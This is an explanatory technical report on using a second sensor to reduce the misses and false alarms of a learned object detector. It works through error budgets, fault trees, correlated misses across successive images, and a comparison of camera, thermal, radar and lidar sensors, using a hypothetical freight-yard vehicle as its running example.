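# Combining Sensors to Reduce the Error Rates of a Machine Learning Detector

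## Detection errors and the reasons for adding a second sensor

A learned detector is software, usually a neural network, that developers train on labelled examples to report whether an object or event is present in sensor readings. They build these detectors to find people near factory robots, obstacles on railway tracks and smoke over forests. All of them make mistakes, often more than a safety target allows. Engineers commonly add another sensor, such as a radar or thermal camera alongside an ordinary camera, hoping it will catch what the detector misses. How much this helps depends on the sensors, how engineers combine them, and whether anyone can show that the combination works.

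In a hypothetical example, a driverless vehicle moves trailers around a freight yard and has to stop for people on foot. It carries a camera, and a learned detector searches each image for people. The detector can miss a person (a false negative) or report a person who is not there (a false alarm, or false positive). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calls the object in a false alarm a "ghost". It also lists errors in which the system finds the object but gets its position, speed or meaning wrong.

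A miss is the worse error for the person in the yard, but false alarms can also cause harm. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets limits on both errors in its example of a stop sign detector. The detector must find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames. It must also have less than a 1% chance in each frame of reporting a sign that isn't there, because a car that brakes unnecessarily may be hit from behind.

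### Scores and thresholds

Given a camera image, a detector typically outputs a set of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly its contents resemble the target object. Someone must then choose a threshold. The software counts boxes that score at or above it as detections and discards the rest.

Lowering the threshold lets the detector find more of the faint, distant or half-hidden people, but it also mistakes more shadows and signposts for people, because the same threshold applies to everything in the image. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) measured this trade-off for YOLOv8n, a small detector that runs on cheap hardware, using 4,306 test images from a public fire and smoke dataset. The system raised an alarm whenever the highest-scoring box in an image reached the threshold. The table restates the measured rates as counts.

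| Threshold | Missed, per 1,000 images with fire or smoke | False alarms, per 1,000 images without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 173 | 7 |
| Set for at most 10% misses | 98 | 13 |
| 0.25 | 43 | 24 |
| Set for at most 1% misses | 9 | 92 |

Sandireddy set the threshold for a chosen miss rate by sorting the scores of fire and smoke images held back for this purpose and taking the threshold from the sorted list. With 999 images and a 1% target, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, so nine images fall below it. A new fire image from the same mix of scenes then has at most a 1% chance of falling below the threshold, averaged over possible sets of held-back images. The procedure does not limit the false alarm rate, which depends on the detector.

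The last step down the table is the expensive one. Going from 43 misses to 9 nearly quadruples the false alarms. A camera that takes one picture a minute over a forest with no fire takes 1,440 a day, and at these rates it would raise about 35 false alarms a day with the threshold at 0.25 and about 132 with the strict setting. (An ordinary hillside would probably do better than that, since many of the test images without fire show scenes that resemble it.)

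A developer also cannot simply reuse a threshold from another product, because the same threshold can produce different error rates in different detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, YOLOv5s missed 8.4% of the fire and smoke images in the same test, about half as many as YOLOv8n.

A miss rate also depends on whether it counts objects or images. At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv8n found only 72% of the individual fires and smoke plumes that annotators had marked, but it raised an alarm on almost 96% of the images that contained any. The usual convention for counting boxes is stricter than an alarm requires, since a slightly misplaced box can still trigger a correct alarm. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, a predicted box counts as a hit only if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, and the miss rate is misses divided by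 the sum of hits and misses.

The yard vehicle needs yet another unit, the encounter, which is one occasion on which a person is present and the vehicle must detect them in time. If the detector loses someone for two frames but finds them again with plenty of room left to brake, the encounter is a success. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, argues that only the design of the entire system shows which sensing failures matter for safety. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) applies a simple version of this idea to single images. It treats pedestrians in the foreground as safety-critical and caps the threshold at the value with the fewest misses among them. Zero misses on a validation set would be a good sign, but would not guarantee zero misses on other images.

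### Why more training may not be enough

Some misses lie beyond the reach of any threshold. The worst ones that Sandireddy shows have a score of 0.00, meaning that the detector produced no box at all, even though he kept every box scoring as little as 0.001. Some were tiny fires on the horizon or faint plumes in haze. (Others were arguable, such as the steam from a power station's cooling towers, which annotators had labelled as smoke.)

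Collecting more data and retraining the detector often reduces its errors, up to a point. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls uncertainty epistemic when it comes from too little data, and aleatoric when it comes from noise or from things the sensor never measured. Engineers can check for epistemic uncertainty by plotting accuracy against the amount of training data. If the curve is still rising, more data will help. However, more data of the same kind will not recover what the sensor failed to record. A camera cannot show what is behind a parked trailer, and in fog or darkness its image of a distant person may hold too little detail for any software to use.

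Rare cases cause a different difficulty because training normally minimises the average error over all examples, so a network can do well by getting the common cases right even if it gets the unusual ones wrong. Safety depends a good deal on the unusual cases, which Paterson and colleagues note are often the hardest to collect. An average can also hide a high error rate on these cases. When Sandireddy set the threshold for at most 5% misses overall, YOLOv8n still missed about 8% of the images that showed smoke without flames, and faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

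*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes the same problem with a detector for a robot arm that must stop when a person comes near. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people marked in the test images, about 25%. The researchers deliberately filled the test set with hard examples, so this figure does not estimate the miss rate during an ordinary factory shift. The weak cases were people bending down to tie a shoe, people hidden behind the box they were carrying, and people completely covered by protective suits.

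Checking more frames from the same camera may not reduce missed detections as much as a simple calculation suggests. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that if the system fails only when the detector misses a person in nine consecutive frames, the probability of failure is 0.2518 to the ninth power, which is below their limit of one in 100,000. They note that this calculation is valid only if misses in different frames are independent. Someone crouching to tie a shoelace, for example, stays crouched for much longer than nine frames, so whatever caused the detector to miss them in the first frame is probably still present in the ninth.

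More pictures of crouching people might well fix that gap, and the paper lists this among the possible remedies. The argument for another sensor is strongest where the picture is poor, or where a rare case comes up that nobody thought to photograph.

### Redundancy, diversity and complementary sensors

A channel is one sensor and the software that turns its readings into detections. Redundancy means having more than one channel that can do the same detection task. Two identical cameras running identical software are redundant, so if a stone cracks one lens, the other camera still works. At dusk, however, both cameras produce the same dim picture, so both channels will probably miss the same man in dark overalls.

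Channels are diverse if they differ in design, for instance because different teams trained their networks on different data. Two different networks that use the same camera are diverse, but both still lack any information the camera fails to capture. Sensors are complementary if they tend to fail under different conditions, so that one covers the other's weak cases. A thermal camera registers heat and needs no daylight, so it is useful at dusk. On a hot afternoon, when a person is hardly warmer than the asphalt, the detector may have to rely on the ordinary camera.

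*True Redundancy*, written by Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems, uses "complementary" for sensors that each cover only some elements of the scene, and contrasts them with redundant sensors that each cover all of it. As this report uses the term, two sensors can be both complementary and redundant if each can do the entire job but they fail in different situations.

The number of sensors is a poor measure of redundancy. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) discusses "incomplete" redundancy, in which each sensor supplies only part of the information the task requires, and argues for judging redundancy by the capabilities and failure conditions it covers. For example, a front radar on the yard vehicle does not help when the vehicle reverses. Even a well-chosen pair of sensors can fail together, because conditions that degrade one type of sensor sometimes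 degrade another at the same time, as *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out.

### Three ways to build the system

Engineers can feed the data from every sensor into one network that produces a single output. For rail level crossings, *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes systems that project the points from a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, onto the camera's image plane and pass the result to a single network. Other single-network designs partly process each sensor's data before merging the intermediate results.

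Designers can instead let each channel make its own decision and then combine the decisions by a rule. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) calls this late fusion and notes that designers often choose it for safety-critical functions because one channel can keep working when the other breaks. For the yard vehicle, the simplest rule is to stop if either channel reports a person. But late fusion can miss a person whom a single network would detect. If the camera image holds a faint shape and the radar a faint echo from the same spot, a single network could learn that the two together mean a person, whereas separate channels may each discard their half of the evidence as too weak.

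In a third design, Kurzidem and colleagues back up their learned detector with a much simpler motion detector from classical computer vision. The motion detector involves no learning and does not rely on what a person looks like, so an odd pose or a strange suit does not affect it as long as the person moves. However, it cannot detect someone who stands still, and by itself it cannot tell a worker from one of the transport vehicles that the robot arm is supposed to ignore. In their set-up it also uses the same cameras as the learned detector, so a covered lens would blind both.

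The choice among these designs affects what engineers can later prove about the system. When the channels are separate, including when a learned detector is paired with a simple channel, engineers can replay recorded encounters through each channel and count its misses. A network that takes in both sensors has no separate miss rate for the camera or the radar, because it combines their data before making any decision. Switching off the radar input only shows how the network behaves without radar, a condition it may never have met in training, so this test does not measure the camera's contribution. Engineers can therefore test only the complete system, and if the target is one miss in a million encounters, they need millions of encounters to do so.

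If two channels each miss one encounter in a thousand, and their errors are statistically independent (knowing that one has erred does not change the probability that the other errs), both miss together in one encounter in a million. Each channel then needs only enough testing to establish its own rate of one in a thousand, rather than the combined rate of one in a million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) describes this reduction in testing and warns that it cannot be assumed in general when the errors are dependent.

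Mobileye builds its commercial case on the same arithmetic. It estimates that validating a system that merges its sensors early would take hundreds of millions of hours of data for each software update, while a camera channel or a radar and lidar channel tested alone would take tens of thousands. The second figure is roughly the square root of the first, as expected if the two channels have equal and independent miss probabilities. The saving shrinks if the channels tend to miss the same things. Early merging may still produce fewer errors in practice, but separate channels make the error rate easier to measure, and a team that has to convince a regulator may reasonably prefer them for that reason.

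### Safety arguments and credit

The safety argument, also called a safety case, is the document that has to convince readers that the system is safe. Paterson and colleagues describe it as a body of evidence together with a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. Writers often draw it as a tree with a main claim at the top, such as "the yard vehicle stops for people reliably enough". Smaller claims below it together support the main claim, perhaps one about each channel and one about the rule that combines them, and the branches end in evidence such as test results. Writers also state the context and the assumptions, and the argument holds only while those do. For example, tests on dry days in a well-lit yard support claims only about those conditions.

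Claiming credit for a second sensor means counting a stated reduction in risk as achieved because the sensor is there. Suppose the yard vehicle's camera channel misses one encounter in a hundred, and the vehicle stops if either channel reports a person. To claim that adding a radar cuts misses to a tenth, the makers must show that the radar channel detects at least nine in ten of the people the camera channel misses. Detecting nine in ten people in general is weaker evidence, because someone mostly hidden behind a trailer is hard for both sensors to detect. Converting the improved miss rate into a rate of dangerous failures per hour takes further information, starting with how often people walk in front of the vehicle. If the makers cannot supply the evidence, they cannot claim credit for the radar, even though it may still save a life.

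## Setting the system target and the error budget

The makers of the yard vehicle can work backwards from the harm they want to prevent to the error rates they can accept. For missed people, they multiply three quantities:

hazard rate = encounters per hour × miss probability × probability that a miss causes harm

The tolerable hazard rate is the highest frequency of a dangerous failure that the system may have, usually per hour. Suppose the yard's operator will accept at most one collision with an undetected person in 10,000 hours of driving. One person an hour walks into the vehicle's path, and nine in ten of the people it fails to detect step aside, so one miss in ten ends in a collision. The permitted miss probability is then 0.0001 ÷ (1 × 0.1), or 0.001 per encounter. (Round numbers keep the arithmetic easy to follow. At this rate a vehicle that works 5,000 hours a year would hit someone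 every two years, and a real operator would probably demand much better.)

The permitted miss probability depends on the yard as much as on the vehicle. It falls to 0.0001 if ten people an hour cross the vehicle's path. It falls to 0.0002 if only one person an hour crosses, but ear defenders keep people from hearing the vehicle and half the misses end in a collision.

False alarms must be counted differently, because they happen when nobody is in the path. The makers divide the time when the path is empty into decision windows, and the software decides once per window whether to stop. The yard vehicle has 1,000 empty windows an hour, each lasting a few seconds. If the operator will tolerate 0.1 false stops an hour, or one every ten hours, and every false alarm stops the vehicle, the permitted false alarm probability is 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0001 per window.

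The operator accepts a thousand times as many false stops as collisions. The limit for a single decision is still ten times stricter for false alarms than for misses, because the detector has a thousand chances an hour to raise a false alarm and only one to miss a person.

| | Target | Camera channel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Misses per encounter | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Collisions per hour | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
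| False alarms per empty window | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| False stops per hour | 0.1 | 1 |

Both of the camera channel's error rates are ten times their targets. Moving its threshold would lower one rate but raise the other. A second sensor therefore has to reduce both, and whether it does depends on the rule that combines the two channels.

### Choosing the figure at the top

The calculation starts from a tolerable rate, which someone has to justify. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists several principles that regulators already use. British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing further reductions against their cost. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Another principle starts from the natural death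 rate of the group least likely to die and forbids any significant increase in that group's risk. For driverless cars, researchers often compare the system with an average human driver. Dong and colleagues knew of no commonly accepted practice for systems with learned components, so developers had to borrow from these existing principles.

Developers who compare a new system with an existing one can copy the old system's error rates as targets without knowing how often encounters occur or how much harm each error does. Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*. Their design has eight small satellites, each carrying a neural network that searches images for fires and sends the position of any it finds to the ground as a short text alert. They wrote the safety argument for use over Oregon and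 compared the system with FIRMS, a NASA service that reports fires from satellite data.

FIRMS misses about 5% of fires, so the new system must find 95%. FIRMS also raises an average of 52 false alerts a month, so the new system may raise no more than that. Hawkins and colleagues treat false alerts as a safety matter too, because a crew sent to a nonexistent fire is unavailable for a real one, and operators who receive too many false alerts may start to ignore them or switch the system off.

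The 95% target covers only the fires in Oregon that the satellite's instrument captures. The requirement on the network also excludes fires too weak to meet a published standard for labelling active fires in satellite data. Separately, the whole system must inform the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting. That time depends mostly on how often a satellite passes and how fast the alert travels, so no part of this requirement applies to the network.

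A bigger problem with the limit of 52 is that it is a count for the whole United States, where FIRMS detects about 5,000 fires in an average month. Hawkins and colleagues use the national figures to indicate the performance needed in Oregon. A false alert rate of about 1% might also hold in one state, but the count should be lower because a state has fewer detections. If Oregon accounted for a tenth of the national detections (an invented share), FIRMS would raise about five false alerts a month there. A new system could then raise ten times as many and still meet the limit.

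Hawkins and colleagues' integration test shows how easily a count can mislead. They simulated a satellite pass over Oregon using real images and judged the network's 921 detections by eye, because the FIRMS detections came from images taken at a different time. A generous reading of the ambiguous cases gave no false detections, a moderate reading 27 and a strict reading 96. They compared these figures with the monthly limit and concluded that the network met it on the first two readings and marginally missed it on the third.

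That conclusion is too favorable. The strict count is nearly twice the limit of 52, and all three counts come from a single pass, while the satellites would make many passes in a month. Two passes like this one would put even the moderate count over the limit, although a pass over fewer fires might well produce fewer false detections. The moderate count is about 3% of all detections, roughly three times the FIRMS rate.

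The missed-fire results were much better, at no more than 0.76% on any reading. In a separate check using images chosen by a team that had not developed the network, every urban image failed because the network made large numbers of false detections. Hawkins and colleagues respond that the safety argument should include an explicit statement that the network is unsuitable for urban areas.

The researchers also mention that responders may be able to check an alert against observations from the ground. This would be a second channel of a sort, but they don't count it in the safety calculation, so the network alone must still meet the limit of 52. To count it, they would need to know how many false alerts observers can rule out before a crew sets off, and how often observers wrongly dismiss a real fire. Without such data, it is reasonable to treat ground observation as a safety margin of unknown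 size. Checking alerts also doesn't help with a fire that never triggered one.

### Dividing the target among causes

The yard operator's total tolerance for collisions has to cover worn brakes and bad route planning as well as missed people. The limit of one collision in 10,000 hours covers only missed people, so the makers must set aside part of the total for other causes. Those causes can account for a large share of collisions. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examined collisions by driving planners trained in a single process, from sensor data to planned path. Between 71% and 85% of the collisions involved objects that the planner had detected, while 10.6% to 20.7% involved objects it had not.

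Engineers often divide the total with a fault tree, a diagram with the dangerous event at the top and its possible causes below. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities roughly add up when they are small. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Dong and colleagues first search systematically for hazards by asking what would follow if each function did too much, too little or nothing. They then build the tree and adjust the allowances at the bottom until the total at the top is tolerable. If the learned detector cannot meet its allowance, the developers retrain it or improve another component.

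Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, carries this division down to a single image. His example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A camera and a neural network look for no-entry signs as the aircraft taxis, and the system warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. (It can also brake by itself, but Pai considers only the warning.)

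| Event | Permitted probability |
|---|---|
| The warning malfunctions | 0.001 per flight hour |
| The detector misses a sign, counted over a flight | 0.0004 per flight |
| The detector misses a sign, after allowing for two signs per flight | 0.0002 |
| The network misses the sign in one image | 0.1 |

The first figure comes from civil aviation guidance, which allows a probability of 0.001 per flight hour for failures with minor effects. Pai's example classes a failed warning as minor because the pilots are already looking for the signs, and the system is there in case something distracts them. The target therefore already takes the pilots into account, and reducing the hazard rate again because a pilot would probably notice the sign would count them twice.

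An earlier fault tree for the same system supplies the second figure, and Pai halves it because an average flight passes two signs. To reach the last row, he works out how the system turns images into a decision. It has time to examine twelve images of a sign, and it confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The system therefore misses the sign when the network fails on seven or more. If each image has the same miss probability *p*, and misses in different images are independent, the probability of missing the sign is

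P(miss) = Σ C(12, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>12 − *i*</sup>, summed from *i* = 7 to 12

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images out of twelve. The result reaches the limit of 0.0002 when *p* is about 0.124, and Pai rounds this down to 0.1 for safety. At 0.1, the formula gives about 0.00005, a quarter of the allowance.

A network that fails on one image in ten seems good enough for a system that may miss at most one sign in 5,000 only because we assumed that its failures in different images are independent. Suppose that one sign in ten is so faded that the network misses it in all twelve images, while it finds every other sign every time. Its miss rate per image is still 0.1, but the system now misses one sign in ten, 500 times the limit.

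Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. He argues that the formula can still set the requirements, as long as nobody uses it to verify that the system meets them. This argument holds if testers run real image sequences through the system and also check the limit of 0.0002 directly, as specified in his list of requirements. A team that checked only the 0.1 figure could approve a detector that is far too weak.

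His method also leaves false detections for later work, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic. The yard vehicle's makers had to include false detections because false stops have a separate target.

### Why successive images fail together

Whatever hides an object in one image usually hides it in the next, as with the worker tying a shoelace. In *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, Motro and Ghosh (2019) analyze how such runs of misses affect vehicle-tracking software. In their example, a laser-based detector lost a car for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and its black surface absorbed the laser light, and then found it again.

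Tracking software must decide whether such a car is still there. If it assumes that misses are independent and have a probability of 0.05, three in a row reduce its estimated probability that the car exists from 0.999 to 0.11. If it assumes that misses tend to persist, Motro and Ghosh calculate that the estimate falls only to 0.875. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore make a system discard a real car and underestimate its own miss rate.

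Whether misses are consecutive matters as much as how many there are. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle that it has already detected. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. Fourteen misses scattered along the approach would probably do no harm, because the tracker would keep tracking the vehicle through each gap.

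Detection can also stay intermittent until it is too late to avoid a collision. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a simulated crash involving a pedestrian and Apollo, an open-source driving system. Apollo detected the pedestrian about 45% of the time in the four seconds before the crash, and reliably only in the last half second. An average over images would include many correct detections from this encounter, even though it ended in a collision.

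Suppose the yard vehicle's camera channel never detects 1% of the people the vehicle encounters, such as those crouching beside a pallet, and misses each of the others in a random 5% of images. Its miss rate per image is about 6%. Over an encounter with dozens of images, the random misses add almost nothing to the miss rate per encounter, which is about 1%.

False alarms persist too. A signpost that resembles a person may stop the vehicle every time it drives past. If one false alarm lasts for several windows, the vehicle makes one long stop rather than several short ones, so dividing false stops by windows gives only an approximate rate. The makers should count actual stops when they test the vehicle, and they may want to limit how long a stop can last.

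### Which errors lead to a collision

The remaining term in the hazard equation is the probability that a miss causes harm. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimate this probability for driverless cars from recordings of ordinary traffic. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. They do this separately for errors that make the road look safer than it is and errors that make it look more dangerous, then add the results.

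Their worked example covers cars following one another on German motorways, using 150 hours of recordings from drones. They count a situation as dangerous if the car in front is braking, or if it is slower and less than five seconds from a collision. The probability of such a situation was 31% at 80–100 km/h, 18% at 100–130 km/h and 12% at higher speeds. Weighted by the time that cars spend at each speed, the average is about 20%. A target of one severe collision in a million hours therefore permits five severe misses in a million hours. (By their estimate, human drivers on these roads have a severe accident about once in 130,000 hours.)

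False alarms matter little in this example, because at 130 km/h a false alarm that triggers hard braking for one second causes a severe collision only if the car behind is following at less than 20 metres. They could matter more on other roads or with other vehicles behind.

The same model can also be used in reverse, to predict collisions from measured errors. Oboril and colleagues tested a research detector on 1.4 hours of laser data and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. Counting every frame as a separate error gives about 12 errors an hour, from which the model predicts a severe collision roughly every 25 minutes. Counting each miss once would lengthen that interval to more than two hours. Oboril and colleagues note that their method treats one long miss like many short ones, and they plan to include duration in later work. Neither figure describes a commercial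 vehicle, because they used a single academic detector and assumed worst-case speeds.

The multiplication also assumes that errors and dangerous situations occur independently, which is probably not true in the yard. Someone who steps out from behind a trailer is both hard to detect and close to the vehicle, so a miss is more likely to end in a collision than it would be for a person in the open. The makers should therefore estimate the probability of harm from the kinds of encounter that the detector misses, rather than from all encounters.

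Other researchers assess each error by how hard the vehicle would have to brake. With *v* as the speed at which the vehicle is closing on an object that keeps a constant speed, *R* as the distance and *t* as the reaction time, the required deceleration is

*a* = *v*² ÷ 2(*R* − *vt*)

The makers of the yard vehicle can use this formula to define detecting someone "in time". At 5 metres per second and with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the vehicle can stop for a person 10 metres away by braking gently, at 1.5 m/s². For a person 4 metres away, it must brake at 5 m/s². If it can brake at no more than 4 m/s² with a loaded trailer, it must detect the person at least 4.6 metres away, and any later detection counts as a miss.

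*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to three detection systems on two public driving datasets. It scores a missed object by the hardest braking that the object would have required at any moment. It scores a false object by the average braking multiplied by the duration, so a persistent false object scores higher than a brief one. One false object lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 metres per second. Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the thresholds that the researchers chose for critical cases, so a plain count of errors greatly overstates the danger.

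The number of errors that count as critical depends on how possible collisions are modelled. Before scoring an error, Kaul and colleagues check whether the car and the object could collide. Their main check allows both to speed up, brake or swerve within set limits, and ignores lanes. On one dataset, it left 2,946 missed objects that would have required critical braking. A narrower check, which projects a single path for each vehicle, left 47. The broad check includes many harmless cases. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the vehicle's path. The narrower check can overlook collisions caused by a change of course. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors worth examining, but not for certifying a vehicle.

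Two plausible checks differ by a factor of sixty, so relying on a low probability of harm calls for caution. The makers of the yard vehicle could avoid estimating that probability by assuming that every miss ends in a collision. Their permitted miss probability would then be 0.0001 per encounter instead of 0.001, and the camera channel would fall short by a factor of 100.

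## Choosing a sensor that fails under different conditions

The yard vehicle's camera channel misses ten times as many people as its target allows. A second sensor can bring the misses down to the target only by detecting people the camera misses. The makers therefore need to know why the camera misses them, and whether a thermal camera, a lidar or a radar would do better. They can work out much of this from what each sensor measures.

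### What each sensor measures

A camera records visible light in enough detail for a network to tell a person from a forklift, but a single image does not measure distance directly. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, a November 2026 review of camera, lidar and radar faults, reports that cameras work poorly with glare, low sun, condensation, raindrops on the lens and fog, which washes out contrast. A camera channel's false alarms tend to come from things that look like the target. The highest-scoring false alarms from Sandireddy's fire detector included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a bedroom wall lamp.

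A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature. Body heat makes people stand out from most backgrounds by day or night, so developers often pair thermal and ordinary cameras to detect pedestrians, according to *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026). But a thermal camera can miss people on hot asphalt, and it can miss objects too. In one street scene from *Language-Depth Navigated Thermal and Visible Image Fusion* (2025), the infrared image showed pedestrians and distant mountains but not a streetlamp pole or a sign. A vehicle that used only a thermal camera to detect obstacles might hit the pole. Hot exhausts and sun-warmed metal can also cause false alarms.

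A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The distance is the speed of light multiplied by the time and divided by two, so an echo from a person 10 metres away returns after about 67 billionths of a second. Thousands of these measurements make a three-dimensional map, and because the lidar supplies its own light, it works in the dark. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes systems that pick out the lidar points above the road surface, and an improved method that first builds a model of the empty crossing. Neither relies on a person's appearance, so a crouching person is no harder to detect than a suitcase of the same size. However, neither can distinguish the person from the suitcase, and the improved method assumes that the ground is roughly flat.

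Fog, rain and snow scatter the laser light, very dark surfaces absorb it, and airborne dust can return echoes of its own. The effect of fog is simple to estimate. Visibility, *V*, is the distance at which a dark object's contrast has fallen to 2%. At a distance *r*,

remaining contrast = exp(−*σr*), and remaining lidar echo = exp(−2*σr*), where *σ* = 3.912 ÷ *V*

The lidar formula has the extra 2 because the light crosses the fog twice. If visibility is 20 metres, a person 10 metres away has about 14% of their clear-air contrast in the camera image, and the lidar echo has about 2% of its clear-air strength. A lidar may still detect an echo that weak, and the 2026 review uses these formulas to set the strength of simulated fog, not to predict a lidar's range. But fog weakens both sensors, so a lidar is a poor choice to pair with a camera in a foggy yard.

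A radar sends out radio waves with a wavelength of about 4 millimetres and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them. Fog droplets are too small to scatter these waves much, and darkness has no effect. Metal surroundings are the main difficulty. A wave that bounces off a steel wall on its way back can produce a ghost object where there is nothing, and the strong echo from a trailer can drown out the weak one from a person standing next to it. The radar also can't use movement to distinguish a person standing still from the background. Water or dirt on the radar's cover weakens the signal.

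### Filling in the selection table

The makers can use these properties to choose a sensor. They list the conditions in which the camera channel errs, note how each candidate sensor is expected to perform in each one, and look for conditions in which every sensor fails.

The list should start with the detector's failures in testing, but a test set may lack some kinds of conditions entirely. Kurzidem and colleagues describe their robot arm's operating domain under three headings, which also work as a checklist for a yard. The environment covers light, temperature and airborne particles. Dynamic elements are people, vehicles and the things they carry, with limits such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Scenery covers the layout, including anything that can hide a person or cast a shadow.

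The table below uses the yard vehicle as an example. Its last four rows cover objects or effects that could cause a false alarm when nobody is there.

| Condition | Camera | Thermal camera | Radar | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Low sun shining into the lens | Fails | Works | Works | Works |
| Dense fog | Fails | Weak | Works | Weak |
| Asphalt near body temperature | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
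| Person crouching without moving | Weak | Works | Weak | Works |
| Person standing against a steel trailer | Works | Works | Weak | Works |
| Person in a thick protective suit | Weak | Weak | Works | Works |
| Person hidden behind a trailer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Mud or wet snow over the sensors | Fails | Fails | Weak | Fails |
| Signpost shaped like a person | False alarm | No alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
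| Hot exhaust pipe | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Reflections between steel walls | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| Blown dust | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm |

These marks are predictions from physics, which the makers should replace with test results as they get them. Each mark applies to the whole channel, including its software. A thermal image may show a crouching person clearly, but a network trained only on images of upright people can still miss them.

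No sensor on the vehicle detects a person behind a trailer. The makers could mount sensors on lamp posts to cover the gaps between trailers, or make the vehicle slow down near trailer ends so that it can stop once someone comes into view. Mud is nearly as bad, because one splash can cover every sensor on the front bumper. Mounting the sensors in different places would help, and so would making the vehicle stop when it detects a dirty sensor cover.

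The false alarm rows matter if the makers want the sensors to confirm each other's detections. A thermal camera would probably correct the camera's mistake about the signpost, but a lidar would not, because there is an object there of about the right height.

Some conditions cause many more misses than others, so counting the rows in which a candidate sensor works is not enough. Suppose, with invented counts, that the makers examine 100 encounters in which the camera channel missed a person, out of 10,000 encounters at a yard on a foggy coast, and replay the other sensors' recordings of those 100.

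| Why the camera missed the person | Camera misses | Thermal camera finds | Radar finds | Lidar finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 35 | 35 | 34 | 35 |
| Dense fog | 25 | 10 | 24 | 8 |
| Low sun | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Crouching without moving | 15 | 12 | 8 | 13 |
| Hidden behind a trailer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 81 | 71 |

The radar is the best partner, although it is the worst of the three at finding people who crouch. If the vehicle stops when either channel reports a person, 19 misses remain in 10,000 encounters, and the target allows ten. Ten of the 19 people missed were out of sight of every sensor, so even a radar that detected everyone else would only just meet the target. If the vehicle avoids those ten misses by slowing down near trailer ends, nine remain and the pair narrowly meets the target.

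The best choice of sensor would be different in a yard without dense fog. If the fog row is left out, the lidar detects 63 of the remaining 75 people, the thermal camera 62 and the radar 57. The makers could get the same result by forbidding the vehicle to drive in dense fog.

### Faults that redundancy does not cover

Sensors can also fail because of a fault in the sensor itself. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* sorts faults into five classes by root cause. Hardware faults include dead pixels and ageing lasers. Environmental faults include glare, fog and dirt. Calibration faults are errors in the settings that relate a sensor's readings to the world, such as the direction it points. In this review, software faults are those in the sensor's built-in software, which occur before the data reaches any detector. Synergistic faults are combinations that do more harm together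 than the individual faults would separately, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which condenses and scatters the light.

The review argues that redundancy copes reasonably well with an isolated environmental problem. If the sun blinds the camera, for example, the radar still measures distance. Redundancy may not cope with calibration, software or synergistic faults.

Calibration faults are hard to notice because each sensor still appears to work normally. If vibration turns a lidar by two degrees, the lidar places a person 10 metres away about 35 centimetres to one side of their true position. Software that relies on the camera's shape and the lidar's points coinciding may then treat them as two weak detections and discard both. Giving more weight to the better sensor does not fix this, because neither sensor's data looks bad. A thermal camera must likewise be aligned with the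 ordinary camera before software can merge their images.

Software faults can delay or freeze sensor data. The review comes with a set of 94 simulated faults, including delays of up to 0.8 seconds for a camera and 2 seconds for a radar. At 5 metres per second, the yard vehicle travels 4 metres in 0.8 seconds, so a person it registers as 8 metres away would be only 4 metres away, which is too close to stop with a loaded trailer. A 2-second delay makes the error 10 metres.

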